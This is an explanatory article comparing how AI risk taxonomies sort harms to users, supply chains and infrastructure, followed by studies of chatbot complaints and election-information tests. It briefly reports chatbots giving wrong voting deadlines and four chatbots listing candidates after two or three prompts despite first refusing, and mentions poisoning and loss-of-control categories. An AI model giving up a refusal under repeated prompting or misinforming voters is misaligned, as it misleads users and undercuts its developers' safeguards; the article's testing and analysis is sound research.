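# How Risk Taxonomies for Large AI Models Separate Harms to Users, Supply Chains and Infrastructure

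## What a risk taxonomy is and what a large model depends on

A risk taxonomy for large AI models is a published set of categories for what can go wrong with such models, with rules for placing each risk in a category. A large model here is one that a developer trains on very broad data and that many other people then put to their own uses, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), *The AI risk repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024) brought together 967 risks from 43 taxonomies. Some taxonomies start with the person who reads a model's answer and others with the files, machines and companies behind it, so the same failure can appear under quite different headings.

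### Risk, hazard and harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical guidance for industry. The Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), illustrates the role of consequences with a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby.

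A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes hazard from risk with the example of a language model whose output is biased against some groups. The bias is the hazard, and it becomes a risk once an assessor assigns it a severity and a likelihood. In the example, Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives an index for ranking hazards.

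Calculating a risk is easier than finding the inputs. An engineer can measure how often a type of electrical part fails. But Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns, so nobody can work out a failure rate from the design. Khlaaf also criticizes attempts to list every possible AI harm for leaving out how likely each one is in a given system. On that view, many of the risks in AI taxonomies are what engineers would call hazards.

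Harm is an actual loss or injury to a person, organisation, group or system. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, and they recognise four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. They count an organisation's financial and reputational losses as damage to property, so companies can be victims too. Harm can occur before a model has any users, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training on proprietary material. A near miss, where harm could have followed but did not, counts as a hazard.

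Rao and colleagues adopt the OECD's definitions but note that other authors define risk and harm differently and sometimes swap the two words. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, says that traditional safety engineering treats hazards as sources of physical, environmental and, increasingly, psychological harm, which is a narrower range than the OECD's list.

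### What people use taxonomies for

One use of a risk taxonomy is planning tests. NIST names twelve risks from generative AI and tags its suggested actions with the risks they address. A company worried about confabulation, NIST's word for false output that a model states with confidence, can use that tag to find NIST's advice to set minimum performance thresholds before approving a release. The tag for third-party components leads to supplier checks, such as looking up a vendor in databases of incidents and known weaknesses.

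Auditors use taxonomies as checklists, though Khlaaf doubts that a checklist is enough for a general-purpose model. Such a model has too many possible uses to assess together, so Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, with the operating conditions written down first. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

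Taxonomies also supply the labels used in incident records. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the harm labels on incidents that the OECD collected from media reports between January 2020 and August 2026. An incident can have several labels, so the percentages are shares of labels, not incidents.

A legal category can determine what a company must report. Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a "serious AI incident" with the one then proposed for the European Union's AI Act, but left each jurisdiction to choose its own scope. The same term can still have different meanings. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for risks that arise when AI changes how people, organisations and societies behave.

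The categories also change with politics. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the parent document of the Profile. NIST is now revising the framework. Records sorted under the old and new versions may not be comparable.

### One chatbot request, traced backwards

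Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot how many tablets of a cold remedy are safe to take in a day. The answer arrives in seconds, but many organisations helped produce it.

The customer first deals with an application, which consists of a chat window, the pharmacy's standing instructions to the model, and perhaps a filter that blocks some answers. Bengio and colleagues call the application and the model together an AI system. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own product, and it controls what the application contains.

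The application may send its requests through a gateway, which is software or a service that passes them to several model providers. The pharmacy can run the gateway itself or pay another firm to do so, and whoever runs it controls where each request goes. A gateway should make it easier to change models, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that an application built around one model's peculiarities can still be costly to move.

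The gateway sends the question to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and answers requests for others. If the developer keeps the model private, the provider is the developer or a cloud company working with it. If the developer has published the model for download, any firm with suitable hardware can be the provider.

The machines that run a large model stand in a data centre. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides responsibility for infrastructure among four roles: the user who selects it, the host who makes it available, the integrator who sets it up, and the developer who creates the hardware and basic software. One organisation can hold more than one role, as a hospital does when it runs a model on its own machine. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services,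 Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among the providers of computing. Further up the supply chain, it lists NVIDIA, AMD, TSMC and ASML among the companies that design and manufacture chips and the equipment for making them.

The machines run a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a copy is worth protecting. The model developer produces the weights and decides whether to publish them. After publication, whoever downloads a copy controls it.

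The weights come from a training pipeline, which consists of the data, code, people and stored files used to produce a trained model. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. The developer is responsible for the pipeline but did not build all of it. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the outside resources, which include training frameworks, code libraries, tools for converting models between formats, and sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub that store models and code. Developers also often start from another developer's model, because training one from scratch is difficult.

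Finally, large models depend on data suppliers. Some are companies, such as Scale AI and Mercor, that find or prepare data for model developers. They are responsible for the data they deliver, but the developer is responsible for deciding to accept it. The developer's ability to check that data may be limited, because NIST warns that training data may be too large for people to vet.

Cen and colleagues call an organisation's suppliers "upstream" and its customers "downstream". They mapped links among about 9,700 organisations, and they prefer the word "network" to "chain". One firm may own the cloud, train the model and sell the application. Links can also run in a circle, as when a developer uses customers' conversations to improve the next model.

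A party that controls one step does not necessarily know about the others. The pharmacy knows why its customers ask about tablets, but the developer does not. The developer may know of weaknesses in the model that the pharmacy doesn't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single party fully understands how the whole system works, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that parties may be unable to see or control each other's components.

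### The harmed party, the channel and the place of observation

Any component along this route can suffer harm, pass it on, or be where someone notices it. Much confusion between taxonomies comes from not distinguishing these three roles. The invented example below illustrates the difference.

A data supplier sells a model developer a file of questions and answers about common medicines. While the supplier copies the file between two storage systems, a fault shifts one column and puts a few hundred doses beside the wrong medicine. The developer trains a model on the file, and the model passes the developer's tests because they cover few of the affected medicines. An inference provider installs the new weights on machines that work perfectly. A pharmacy's chatbot that uses the model then tells a customer to take twice the safe dose. The customer does so and falls ill, and a pharmacist who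 hears what happened works out that the chatbot was wrong.

The customer, the pharmacy and the developer are all harmed parties. The pharmacy loses money and trust, and the developer has to retrain a model. The file is damaged too, and the channel runs from it through the pipeline, the weights and the inference provider to the application. The harm is observed at a shop counter, about five organisational boundaries from the fault if the pharmacy buys its gateway from an outside supplier.

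This case would be classified as bad medical information in a taxonomy of harms to users, and as corrupted training data in one that sorts by component. Both classifications are correct, but anyone who adds up the two sets of records will count one event twice. If the developer had caught the shifted column before training, only the second taxonomy would have had an entry, for a damaged file and a near miss.

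NIST's own list mixes the three easily. NIST says it labels each risk by its outcome, object or source. "Data privacy" names something that suffers harm. "Value chain and component integration" is closer to a channel, since it concerns third-party parts that nobody has properly checked. The pharmacy case would fit both that heading and "confabulation", which describes what the customer saw. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), a guide for teams that deploy AI agents, addresses the problem more directly by mapping weaknesses in individual components to the harms they can cause users and others.

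### Two separate beginnings

The habit of starting from the user goes back to early lists of harms from language models. The most influential, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), came from the AI laboratory DeepMind and describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. Its sources were research on ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, along with news reports and civil society groups. It marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" because it was meant to foresee harms as well as describe them.

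Weidinger and colleagues state that their list covers risks from operating models and leaves out risks from training them. The omissions include the working conditions of data annotators and the ethics of hardware supply chains. Their scheme would include the pharmacy's customer, but the data file would appear only as a point of origin, which they cover when discussing remedies. A revised version followed in 2022, again with six areas. Slattery and colleagues chose it as the starting framework for their repository, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited. Later schemes that build on it therefore also start from people and society.

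Computer-security threat lists start instead from assets, the things an organisation needs to protect, and from attackers who might steal, alter or disable them. The standard concerns are confidentiality, integrity and availability. When applied to AI, as in NIST's section on information security, these concerns cover code, training data and weights, much of which Weidinger and colleagues left out of scope. A threat list is less useful when a chatbot repeats a stereotype nobody planted, because there is no attacker and no stolen or broken asset.

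Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by direction. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, and security work protects the system from its surroundings. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology, credits a similar formula to Bloomfield and Rushby. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws the line by intent instead, with safety covering accidents and security covering deliberate harm. The two tests can classify the same problem differently. The shifted column in the pharmacy case looks like a security matter by direction, because something outside the model damaged it, but it is a safety matter by intent, because nobody meant any harm.

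Even supply-chain research covers some components much more than others. Huang and colleagues reviewed 238 papers and 31 online reports. They counted 218 papers on data, models, prompts and code and 66 on applications, but only 11 on platforms, such as hosting sites, cloud services and hardware, and 8 on the tools for building and releasing models. Some papers counted more than once. The search terms probably skewed the count, because they included data poisoning and model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model or its data. Still, the gap is wide enough that a small infrastructure category in a taxonomy may reflect where researchers have looked, and is weak evidence that little goes wrong there.

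## The dimensions by which taxonomies sort risks

Whether a taxonomy can accommodate harms to infrastructure also depends on its dimensions, the questions used to sort risks. Taxonomies commonly sort risks by who caused the harm, which part of the system it came from and when it arose. Fewer sort them by who suffered the harm.

Two hypothetical events illustrate the differences. In the first, an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model from its developer's servers. In the second, a data centre's cooling system fails without any attack, and the centre has to switch off the machines training a model. The developer loses something in both cases, and the data centre's owner also does in the second, but no user is harmed.

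### NIST's four dimensions and twelve risks

NIST's Generative AI Profile describes risks along four dimensions. Lifecycle stage covers design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning. Scope may be a single model or system, a particular application, or the ecosystem beyond any single system or organisation. The source may be the model's design, training, inputs or outputs, or it may be human behaviour or people's interactions with the system. Time scale separates sudden harm, such as the distress caused by a fake image, from slow harm, such as the loss of trust in public institutions after long exposure to disinformation.

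NIST then lists twelve risks:

1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenization (output that is too uniform)
7. human-AI configuration, which includes trusting a system too much or too little
8. information integrity
9. information security
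10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration

The twelve risks have no fixed positions on the four dimensions. According to NIST, a risk's position depends on the model, the system and the use. The dimensions are therefore more like reminders for an assessor, and the actual sorting happens in the flat list.

None of the four dimensions sorts risks by who is harmed. Scope comes closest, but it measures how far a risk reaches, and a risk confined to one system could still hurt a user, a bystander or the developer. The stolen weights fit under information security, but the broken cooling system is harder to place. Information security includes keeping a system available, but NIST's definition of that risk is about attacks. The environmental impacts category covers damage caused by heavy use of computing, not damage to the data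 centre itself.

The harm categories in NIST's parent framework fit both events better. *Framing AI risks* reproduces a NIST chart that separates harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to an organisation includes damage to its operations or reputation, security breaches and lost money. Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to supply chains, the global financial system and the natural environment. NIST did not use these categories to organise the Profile's twelve risks.

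### One footnote, three groups

In a footnote to the Profile, NIST suggests a shorter grouping: technical risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks. It derived this grouping partly from a forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*. Data privacy appears in all three groups. NIST doesn't explain why, but its description of the risk suggests that the term covers different problems. A model can reveal personal details it memorised in training, an attacker can set out to extract such details, and developers can collect personal data on a large scale without people's consent.

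NIST's treatment of supply chains is odder, because it lists value chain and component integration only as a technical risk, although the entry concerns components that pass between organisations. Much of that belongs at the ecosystem level under NIST's own definition of scope. Homogenization is also in the technical group, even though NIST warns that a widely used model can become a single point of failure for the systems built on it. The ecosystem group covers data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property, so a reader who looks only there will miss both risks.

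NIST groups human-AI configuration under misuse, which poorly fits cases such as a patient trusting a chatbot too much. NIST presents the grouping as only one possibility and acknowledges that some risks cut across it. Still, two companies could follow the same NIST footnote and report different numbers of ecosystem risks.

### Cause and consequence in the MIT repository

*The AI risk repository*, from a team led by MIT researchers, has grown since its 2024 edition and, as of March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The original search found 17,288 records, 43 of which qualified, and expert suggestions later added 31 more documents.

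Slattery and colleagues sort this material twice. Their Causal Taxonomy has three dimensions with three possible answers each:

- Entity: a human, an AI system, or "other", which covers interactions between the two and unclear cases.
- Intent: intentional, unintentional, or other.
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment, or other.

Each risk has exactly one value on each dimension, so there are 27 possible combinations. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, and a risk can belong to more than one domain.

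| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
| Misinformation | False information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation |
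| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

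Neither taxonomy has a dimension for the victim. Some subdomains imply a victim, such as users who see toxic content, but a reader can't filter for every risk to developers. The stolen weights are easy to code as human, intentional and before deployment. They fit the subdomain for security weaknesses, which covers development tools and hardware. The cooling failure gets "other" for entity, because neither a person nor an AI system clearly caused it. No subdomain fits it well either. The security subdomain covers weaknesses that someone can exploit, the robustness subdomain covers AI systems that perform badly, and the environmental subdomain mentions data centres because of their energy use.

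In this collection, 62% of the coded risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. Like the counts of supply-chain papers, these shares reflect what authors wrote about. The rules for choosing documents probably affect the shares too. Slattery and colleagues left out any document devoted to a single category of risk. That rule would exclude a specialised list of threats to training data, for example, but allow a broad taxonomy that gives such threats one line.

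The documents also have gaps in coverage, touching on an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. They are hard to compare partly because the same word can refer to different risks. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens.

### Components and stages

Sorting risks by system component helps engineers find the part they need to fix. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a system into four modules and assigns 12 risks and 44 narrower topics to them. The input module receives users' requests, and its risks are unsuitable and hostile prompts. The language model module includes the training data, and its risks are privacy leaks, toxicity and bias, hallucination (roughly NIST's confabulation), and attacks on the model. The toolchain module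 covers risks from software development tools, hardware platforms and external tools. The output module covers harmful, untrue or unhelpful text that reaches the user.

Cui and colleagues illustrate the method with a privacy leak, which they trace to three modules. Each module needs a different fix: stronger defences against hostile prompts, training methods that protect privacy, and repairs to faulty tools. Privacy also appears in three places in NIST's footnote, but in Cui and colleagues' method the repetition is useful because it helps developers see which modules to fix.

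This scheme does not sort risks by victim. The stolen weights could go under the toolchain if the intruder got in through faulty software, so their category depends on the route. A data centre's machines would come under hardware platforms, which fits them better than anything in NIST or the MIT repository. The fit is still imperfect, because a worn-out pump is not a security flaw and Cui and colleagues discuss the toolchain mainly in terms of security.

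*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM's risk atlas similarly sorts risks by where they originate: training data, inference (the running of a trained model), output, agents, or non-technical sources. Classifying attacks also requires information about the attacker. A draft that NIST (2026) released in November sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

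A timeline is another option. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, reviewed 200 papers on text-based models and set out to arrange harms along the course of development. They ended up with five categories, each with three subcategories:

- Pre-deployment harms: training data, environment and resources, and labour.
- Direct output harms: misrepresentation of groups, harmful content, and unreliable answers.
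- Misuse: deliberately harmful content, deception, and attacks on security and privacy.
- Societal and systemic harms: economic disruption, damage to democracy and society, and unequal power and access.
- Downstream application harms: high-stakes decisions, education, and professional and creative work.

The abstract mentions five categories but names only four, omitting the societal one.

Only the first category, pre-deployment, is a stage. Direct output harms and misuse can happen at the same moment and differ in intent. Societal and downstream harms differ in breadth. Even the pre-deployment category includes a harm that continues after deployment. Chen and colleagues use it to cover the water that cools data centres during inference, which continues for as long as people use the model. They classify tampering with published model files as misuse, although the files are damaged before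 a downstream company has built anything with the model.

They also have no dimension for victims. Developers appear only in passing, as companies that copyright holders might sue. The stolen weights would probably fall under security attacks, and therefore under misuse, even though the model never had a user. The failed cooling system fits no category, because the environmental subcategory covers the effects of data centres on their surroundings.

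### Intent and reach

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the shortest scheme, with three categories and eight topics. Malicious use covers criminal activity and AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy. The first two categories differ by whether somebody meant harm. The third is based on reach and covers the effects of widespread use across society.

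None of the eight headings covers a developer's own losses. If the intruder had used AI to break in, the theft would count as a cyberattack because of the tool used, regardless of the victim. Neither an ordinary break-in nor the cooling failure would have an obvious heading.

Bengio and colleagues limited this edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so that it would complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The dropped topics include all three risks in NIST's ecosystem group, although NIST based its grouping partly on the report's forerunner. A company that compared its risk records with both documents could wrongly conclude that privacy was no longer a concern.

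### Sorting by victim

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, do ask who or what suffers. They define seven classes of victim:

- individual people, living or dead
- groups and communities
- institutions and organisations
- animals, plants and other non-human life
- environmental and natural systems
- built and technological entities
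- abstract and social constructs, such as democratic norms or trust

Companies have their own subclass under organisations. Data centres and cloud systems are classed as built entities, along with software and control networks. The theft of the weights is therefore a harm to the developer, which is classed as a company. The cooling failure harms at least the data centre, the company that owns it and the developer whose training run stopped.

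Separate from the classes of victim is a list of 66 types of harm. The list has eleven categories across two domains, harm to individual people and harm to everything else. Economic and corporate harm includes damage to intellectual property, lost business data, lost reputation and disrupted operations, so both test events fit here too.

Khan and Prithula argue for classifying victims on moral grounds. People who judge an act by its total consequences give great weight to harm that spreads across large groups, while people who start from rights look first at individuals and protected groups. An assessor has to record who is harmed to apply either view consistently. They also argue that cybersecurity, which focuses on assets, lacks a good vocabulary for harm to people and society. Classifying victims also lets a taxonomy include harm to companies and machines alongside harm to people.

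Khan and Prithula designed the 66 harms in their scheme to be mutually exclusive, but fraud and loss of employment each appear both as corporate harms and as harms to individuals. Some repetition is inevitable when harms are divided first by victim. They tested each category by considering whether removing it would leave some morally important harm that the remaining categories couldn't describe. This is a reasonable way to show that a category is needed, but it cannot show that two categories don't overlap. Sorting by victim also doesn't distinguish harms by cause. For example, a stolen model and a lost lawsuit both count as harm to a company, even though preventing one would not prevent the other.

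Schemes for labeling real incidents also record who or what was harmed. Golpayegani and colleagues describe AIAAIC, a public collection of more than 2,200 incidents labeled by their impacts on individuals, society, the environment and providers. The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology links each harm to the AI system involved and the entities harmed. These schemes probably include victims because real incidents have actual victims, whereas forecasters have to imagine them.

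### The same risk among different neighbours

Cui and colleagues mention that a flaw in an open-source software library caused ChatGPT to expose some users' chat histories. The table shows which category that leak could fall into under each of five sorting questions, and which other risks would share that category.

| Sorting question | Heading for the leak | Other risks under the heading |
|---|---|---|
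| Which component failed? (Cui and colleagues) | Toolchain | Weaknesses in development tools and hardware |
| What kind of cause? (NIST's footnote) | Technical risks | Confabulation; badly vetted suppliers |
| When did it happen? (*The AI risk repository*) | After deployment | Fraud; overreliance on chatbots |
| What kind of harm? (*The AI risk repository*) | Loss of privacy | A model inferring private facts about someone |
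| Who suffered? (Khan and Prithula) | Customers, as a group | Misleading or defective products |

A taxonomy groups the leak with different risks depending on which fact about it the taxonomy uses. If it sorts by component, the leak goes with a hardware fault that may have hurt nobody, because the effect on customers isn't considered. The leak is grouped with a misleading advertisement when the taxonomy sorts by victim, since the library is then irrelevant.

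The heading a risk is filed under affects what people do next, since they tend to look for one remedy for everything under the same heading. Sorting by component suggests better checks on outside software, while sorting by victim suggests notifying and compensating customers. Sorting by timing is less helpful, because "after deployment" covers most of what can go wrong with a product that people use.

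### Several dimensions or one list

A scheme with several dimensions can record an event's cause, time and victim without making anyone choose among them. It would list the three kinds of privacy risk in NIST's footnote as three records with the same consequence but different causes. Someone could then count privacy risks or technical risks without confusing the two totals.

Separate fields also make records easier to update. Golpayegani and colleagues built a machine-readable model that describes an AI system's use and its risks, partly because the EU's AI Act kept changing while they worked. They went through seven versions of the Act, amendments followed in July 2026, and the list of high-risk uses can change again. If a company stores a system's purpose and its risks as distinct facts, it can check them against new rules without starting over. *Subset* documents a machine-readable format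 for risk and harm that also has separate fields for the type of harm, its likelihood, its magnitude and the chosen response.

A drawback of sorting risks along several dimensions is that somebody has to fill in a field for each one, and the information may not exist. Slattery and colleagues had to code 21% of risks as "other" for entity and 25% as "other" for timing. They could not place roughly one risk in seven in the Causal Taxonomy, usually because the source gave too little detail or did not describe a risk. They have not tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. Each added dimension also multiplies the number of combinations. Their 27 causal combinations and 24 subdomains make 648 cells, and adding Khan and Prithula's seven classes of victim would make 4,536, most of them empty or nearly so.

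A team can go through a simple list of twelve or twenty-four headings in a meeting, and everyone can remember a list of three. Even Slattery and colleagues, who have two taxonomies, recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. But a list's gaps are hard to notice while using it. A team that worked through all 24 subdomains would not be prompted to think about cooling equipment. Adding more headings of the same kind would not necessarily help, because they describe what AI systems do to the world.

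NIST's list of twelve risks doesn't sort them by who is harmed, and for harms to developers and data centres, that matters more than the list's length. A company could keep the twelve risks as its checklist and add a field to its records for the harmed party, using the categories of people, organisations and ecosystems from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The broken cooling system would still fit none of the twelve risks well, but a search for harm to organisations would find it.

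## Harms to individual users

User-level harm is harm to an identifiable person that arises from using a model or from a model's output about them. It includes harm to people who have never used the product, such as someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image. A taxonomy's field for the harmed party is easiest to fill in when that party is a person talking to a chatbot.

### Five kinds of harm

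Most taxonomies cover five kinds of harm to a person, under different headings.

| Kind of harm | NIST | The AI risk repository | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Confabulation; information integrity | False information | Unreliable answers; harmful content |
| Harmful or abusive content | Dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content | Toxic content | Harmful content; deliberately harmful content |
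| Loss of privacy | Data privacy | Loss of privacy | Training data; attacks on security and privacy |
| Discrimination | Harmful bias or homogenization | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | Misrepresentation of groups |
| Over-reliance and emotional dependence | Human-AI configuration | Overreliance and unsafe use | No heading of its own |

False information appears twice in the last column because Chen and colleagues searched for "misinformation" under harmful content and for "hallucination" under reliability. A wrong election date from a chatbot could fall under either category.

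NIST separates threats, incitement and recommendations to self-harm from obscene and abusive imagery, which includes sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. The first category mostly affects the person who reads it, while the images can injure the people they depict.

Privacy loss covers leaks or unauthorized use of health or location data, and the re-identification of people in supposedly anonymous records. Filters can catch some personal details in a model's output, but Chen and colleagues note that filters cannot stop a model from inferring private facts from indirect clues. Users can also lose their privacy without any fault in the model, for instance when someone steals stored prompts from a hosting company.

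Discrimination includes stereotypes and worse performance for some groups or languages. Over-reliance includes trusting a system's output too readily, treating the system as a person, and becoming emotionally entangled with it.

### From output to injury

A language model writes by predicting the next word from patterns in its training data. As NIST explains, this process can produce false statements that often sound as confident as true ones. A false statement causes injury only if someone believes it and acts on it. In NIST's medical example, a model summarises a patient's records incorrectly, a doctor relies on the summary, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. The doctor is the user, but the patient suffers the injury. If the doctor had checked the original records, the same false summary would have been a near miss.

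Emotional dependence on a chatbot can harm users even when none of its statements are false. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit discussions of chatbots and found users who had come to see a chatbot as a friend. The chatbot's familiar manner changed when the company updated the model. One user compared the experience to watching a friend undergo a slow lobotomy, and Li and colleagues interpret such reactions as grief. Each message may be unobjectionable, and the harm comes from a change to the product after months of attachment, so a filter that checks messages one at a time would not catch it.

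Dependence can also be less dramatic. A user with ADHD wrote on Reddit that when they said they couldn't do something, chatbots never questioned it and just suggested ways around it.

### Why this class is the easiest to observe

Harms to individual users can be easier to detect and trace than harms to supply chains. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline. The voter is identifiable, can complain and knows which product gave the answer. The app has probably kept the conversation, so anyone with access to it can compare the answer with the official date. The error will also surface within weeks, when the election office turns the voter away. A corrupted training file, by contrast, may go unnoticed for months because there is no complaint, transcript or obvious culprit.

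These advantages explain why user-level harm comes to light through complaints, outside testing, companies' reviews of their own logs, and lawsuits by injured people.

### Complaints

Many people who have a bad experience with a chatbot post about it online. Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts and their comments from 51 Reddit communities, covering the period from ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 to June 1, 2025. They kept posts that named at least one of seven chatbots or model families: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. After they removed duplicates and very short comments, 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments remained.

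The language model GPT-4.1-mini then extracted the problems that users described. It assigned each problem to one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's parent framework, which differ from the Profile's twelve risks. Li and colleagues labeled 200 entries by hand, and the model chose the same category 87% of the time.

Complaints about validity and reliability, such as wrong facts and inconsistent performance, averaged 61.3% of reports across the seven chatbots. Accountability and transparency followed at 16.1%, then security and resilience at 10.1%. Safety, which included emotional over-reliance, accounted for 6.4% of all reports, fairness for 4.5%, privacy for 3.9% and explainability for 1.2%.

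The mix of complaints varied by product. Li and colleagues compared each chatbot's reports with the numbers they would expect if every chatbot had the same mix. ChatGPT had more reports than expected about safety and fairness, Gemini about privacy, and Claude about security and resilience, particularly unstable or interrupted service. Users usually can't tell whether a software fault or a lack of computing capacity caused an outage.

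These figures are shares of complaints, not rates of harm. The study did not count conversations that went well, so it cannot show that one chatbot is more dangerous than another. Top-ranking Reddit posts also do not represent Reddit as a whole, let alone everyone who uses chatbots.

The reports also vary widely in severity. One user with cancer felt hurt when ChatGPT seemed to suggest that a better diet and more exercise could have prevented the disease. Another praised Mistral for writing gory and sexual scenes, which Li and colleagues still counted as a safety risk.

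### Outside tests

Testers can look for harms to users without waiting for a complaint. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), written by the nonprofit's founder, describes the design. The testers took popular questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had analysed 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

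In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The testers judged that fewer than half of these, 5.9% of all answers, could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The testers also asked four questions in Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Of the Spanish voting answers, 32% were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. This test of false information therefore also gave evidence of unequal performance between languages, which belongs under discrimination.

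McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the test for the US broadcaster NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, includes an example from Michigan's 4th congressional district, where Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. It also summarises the companies' replies:

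- Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that the testers did part of the research through an API, a connection meant for software developers, so some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.
- Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions.
- OpenAI said that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

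OpenAI's objection seems to concern a separate test, in which NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five refused at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts. The objection is weaker against the voting-logistics test, whose questions came from popular searches. Anthropic's objection is more relevant to that test, and the nonprofit's answer relies on an internal comparison.

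Other tests in 2026 produced different error rates, partly because the testers counted different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026).

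In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post journalists Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had made for addresses across the United States. One ChatGPT guide included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Errors often came from inaccurate websites that the chatbots cited, and AI appeared to have helped produce those sites. A voter or tester can spot this kind of error in the answer, but retraining the model would not correct the website.

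All these tests measured hazards. None of the published error rates shows how many people missed a vote because of a chatbot.

### Company logs and lawsuits

Testers choose their own questions, so their results don't show how often users ask those questions. Companies can measure this from their logs. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% of US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. If the whole sample came from the United States, those shares equal roughly 1,275 and 25 conversations.

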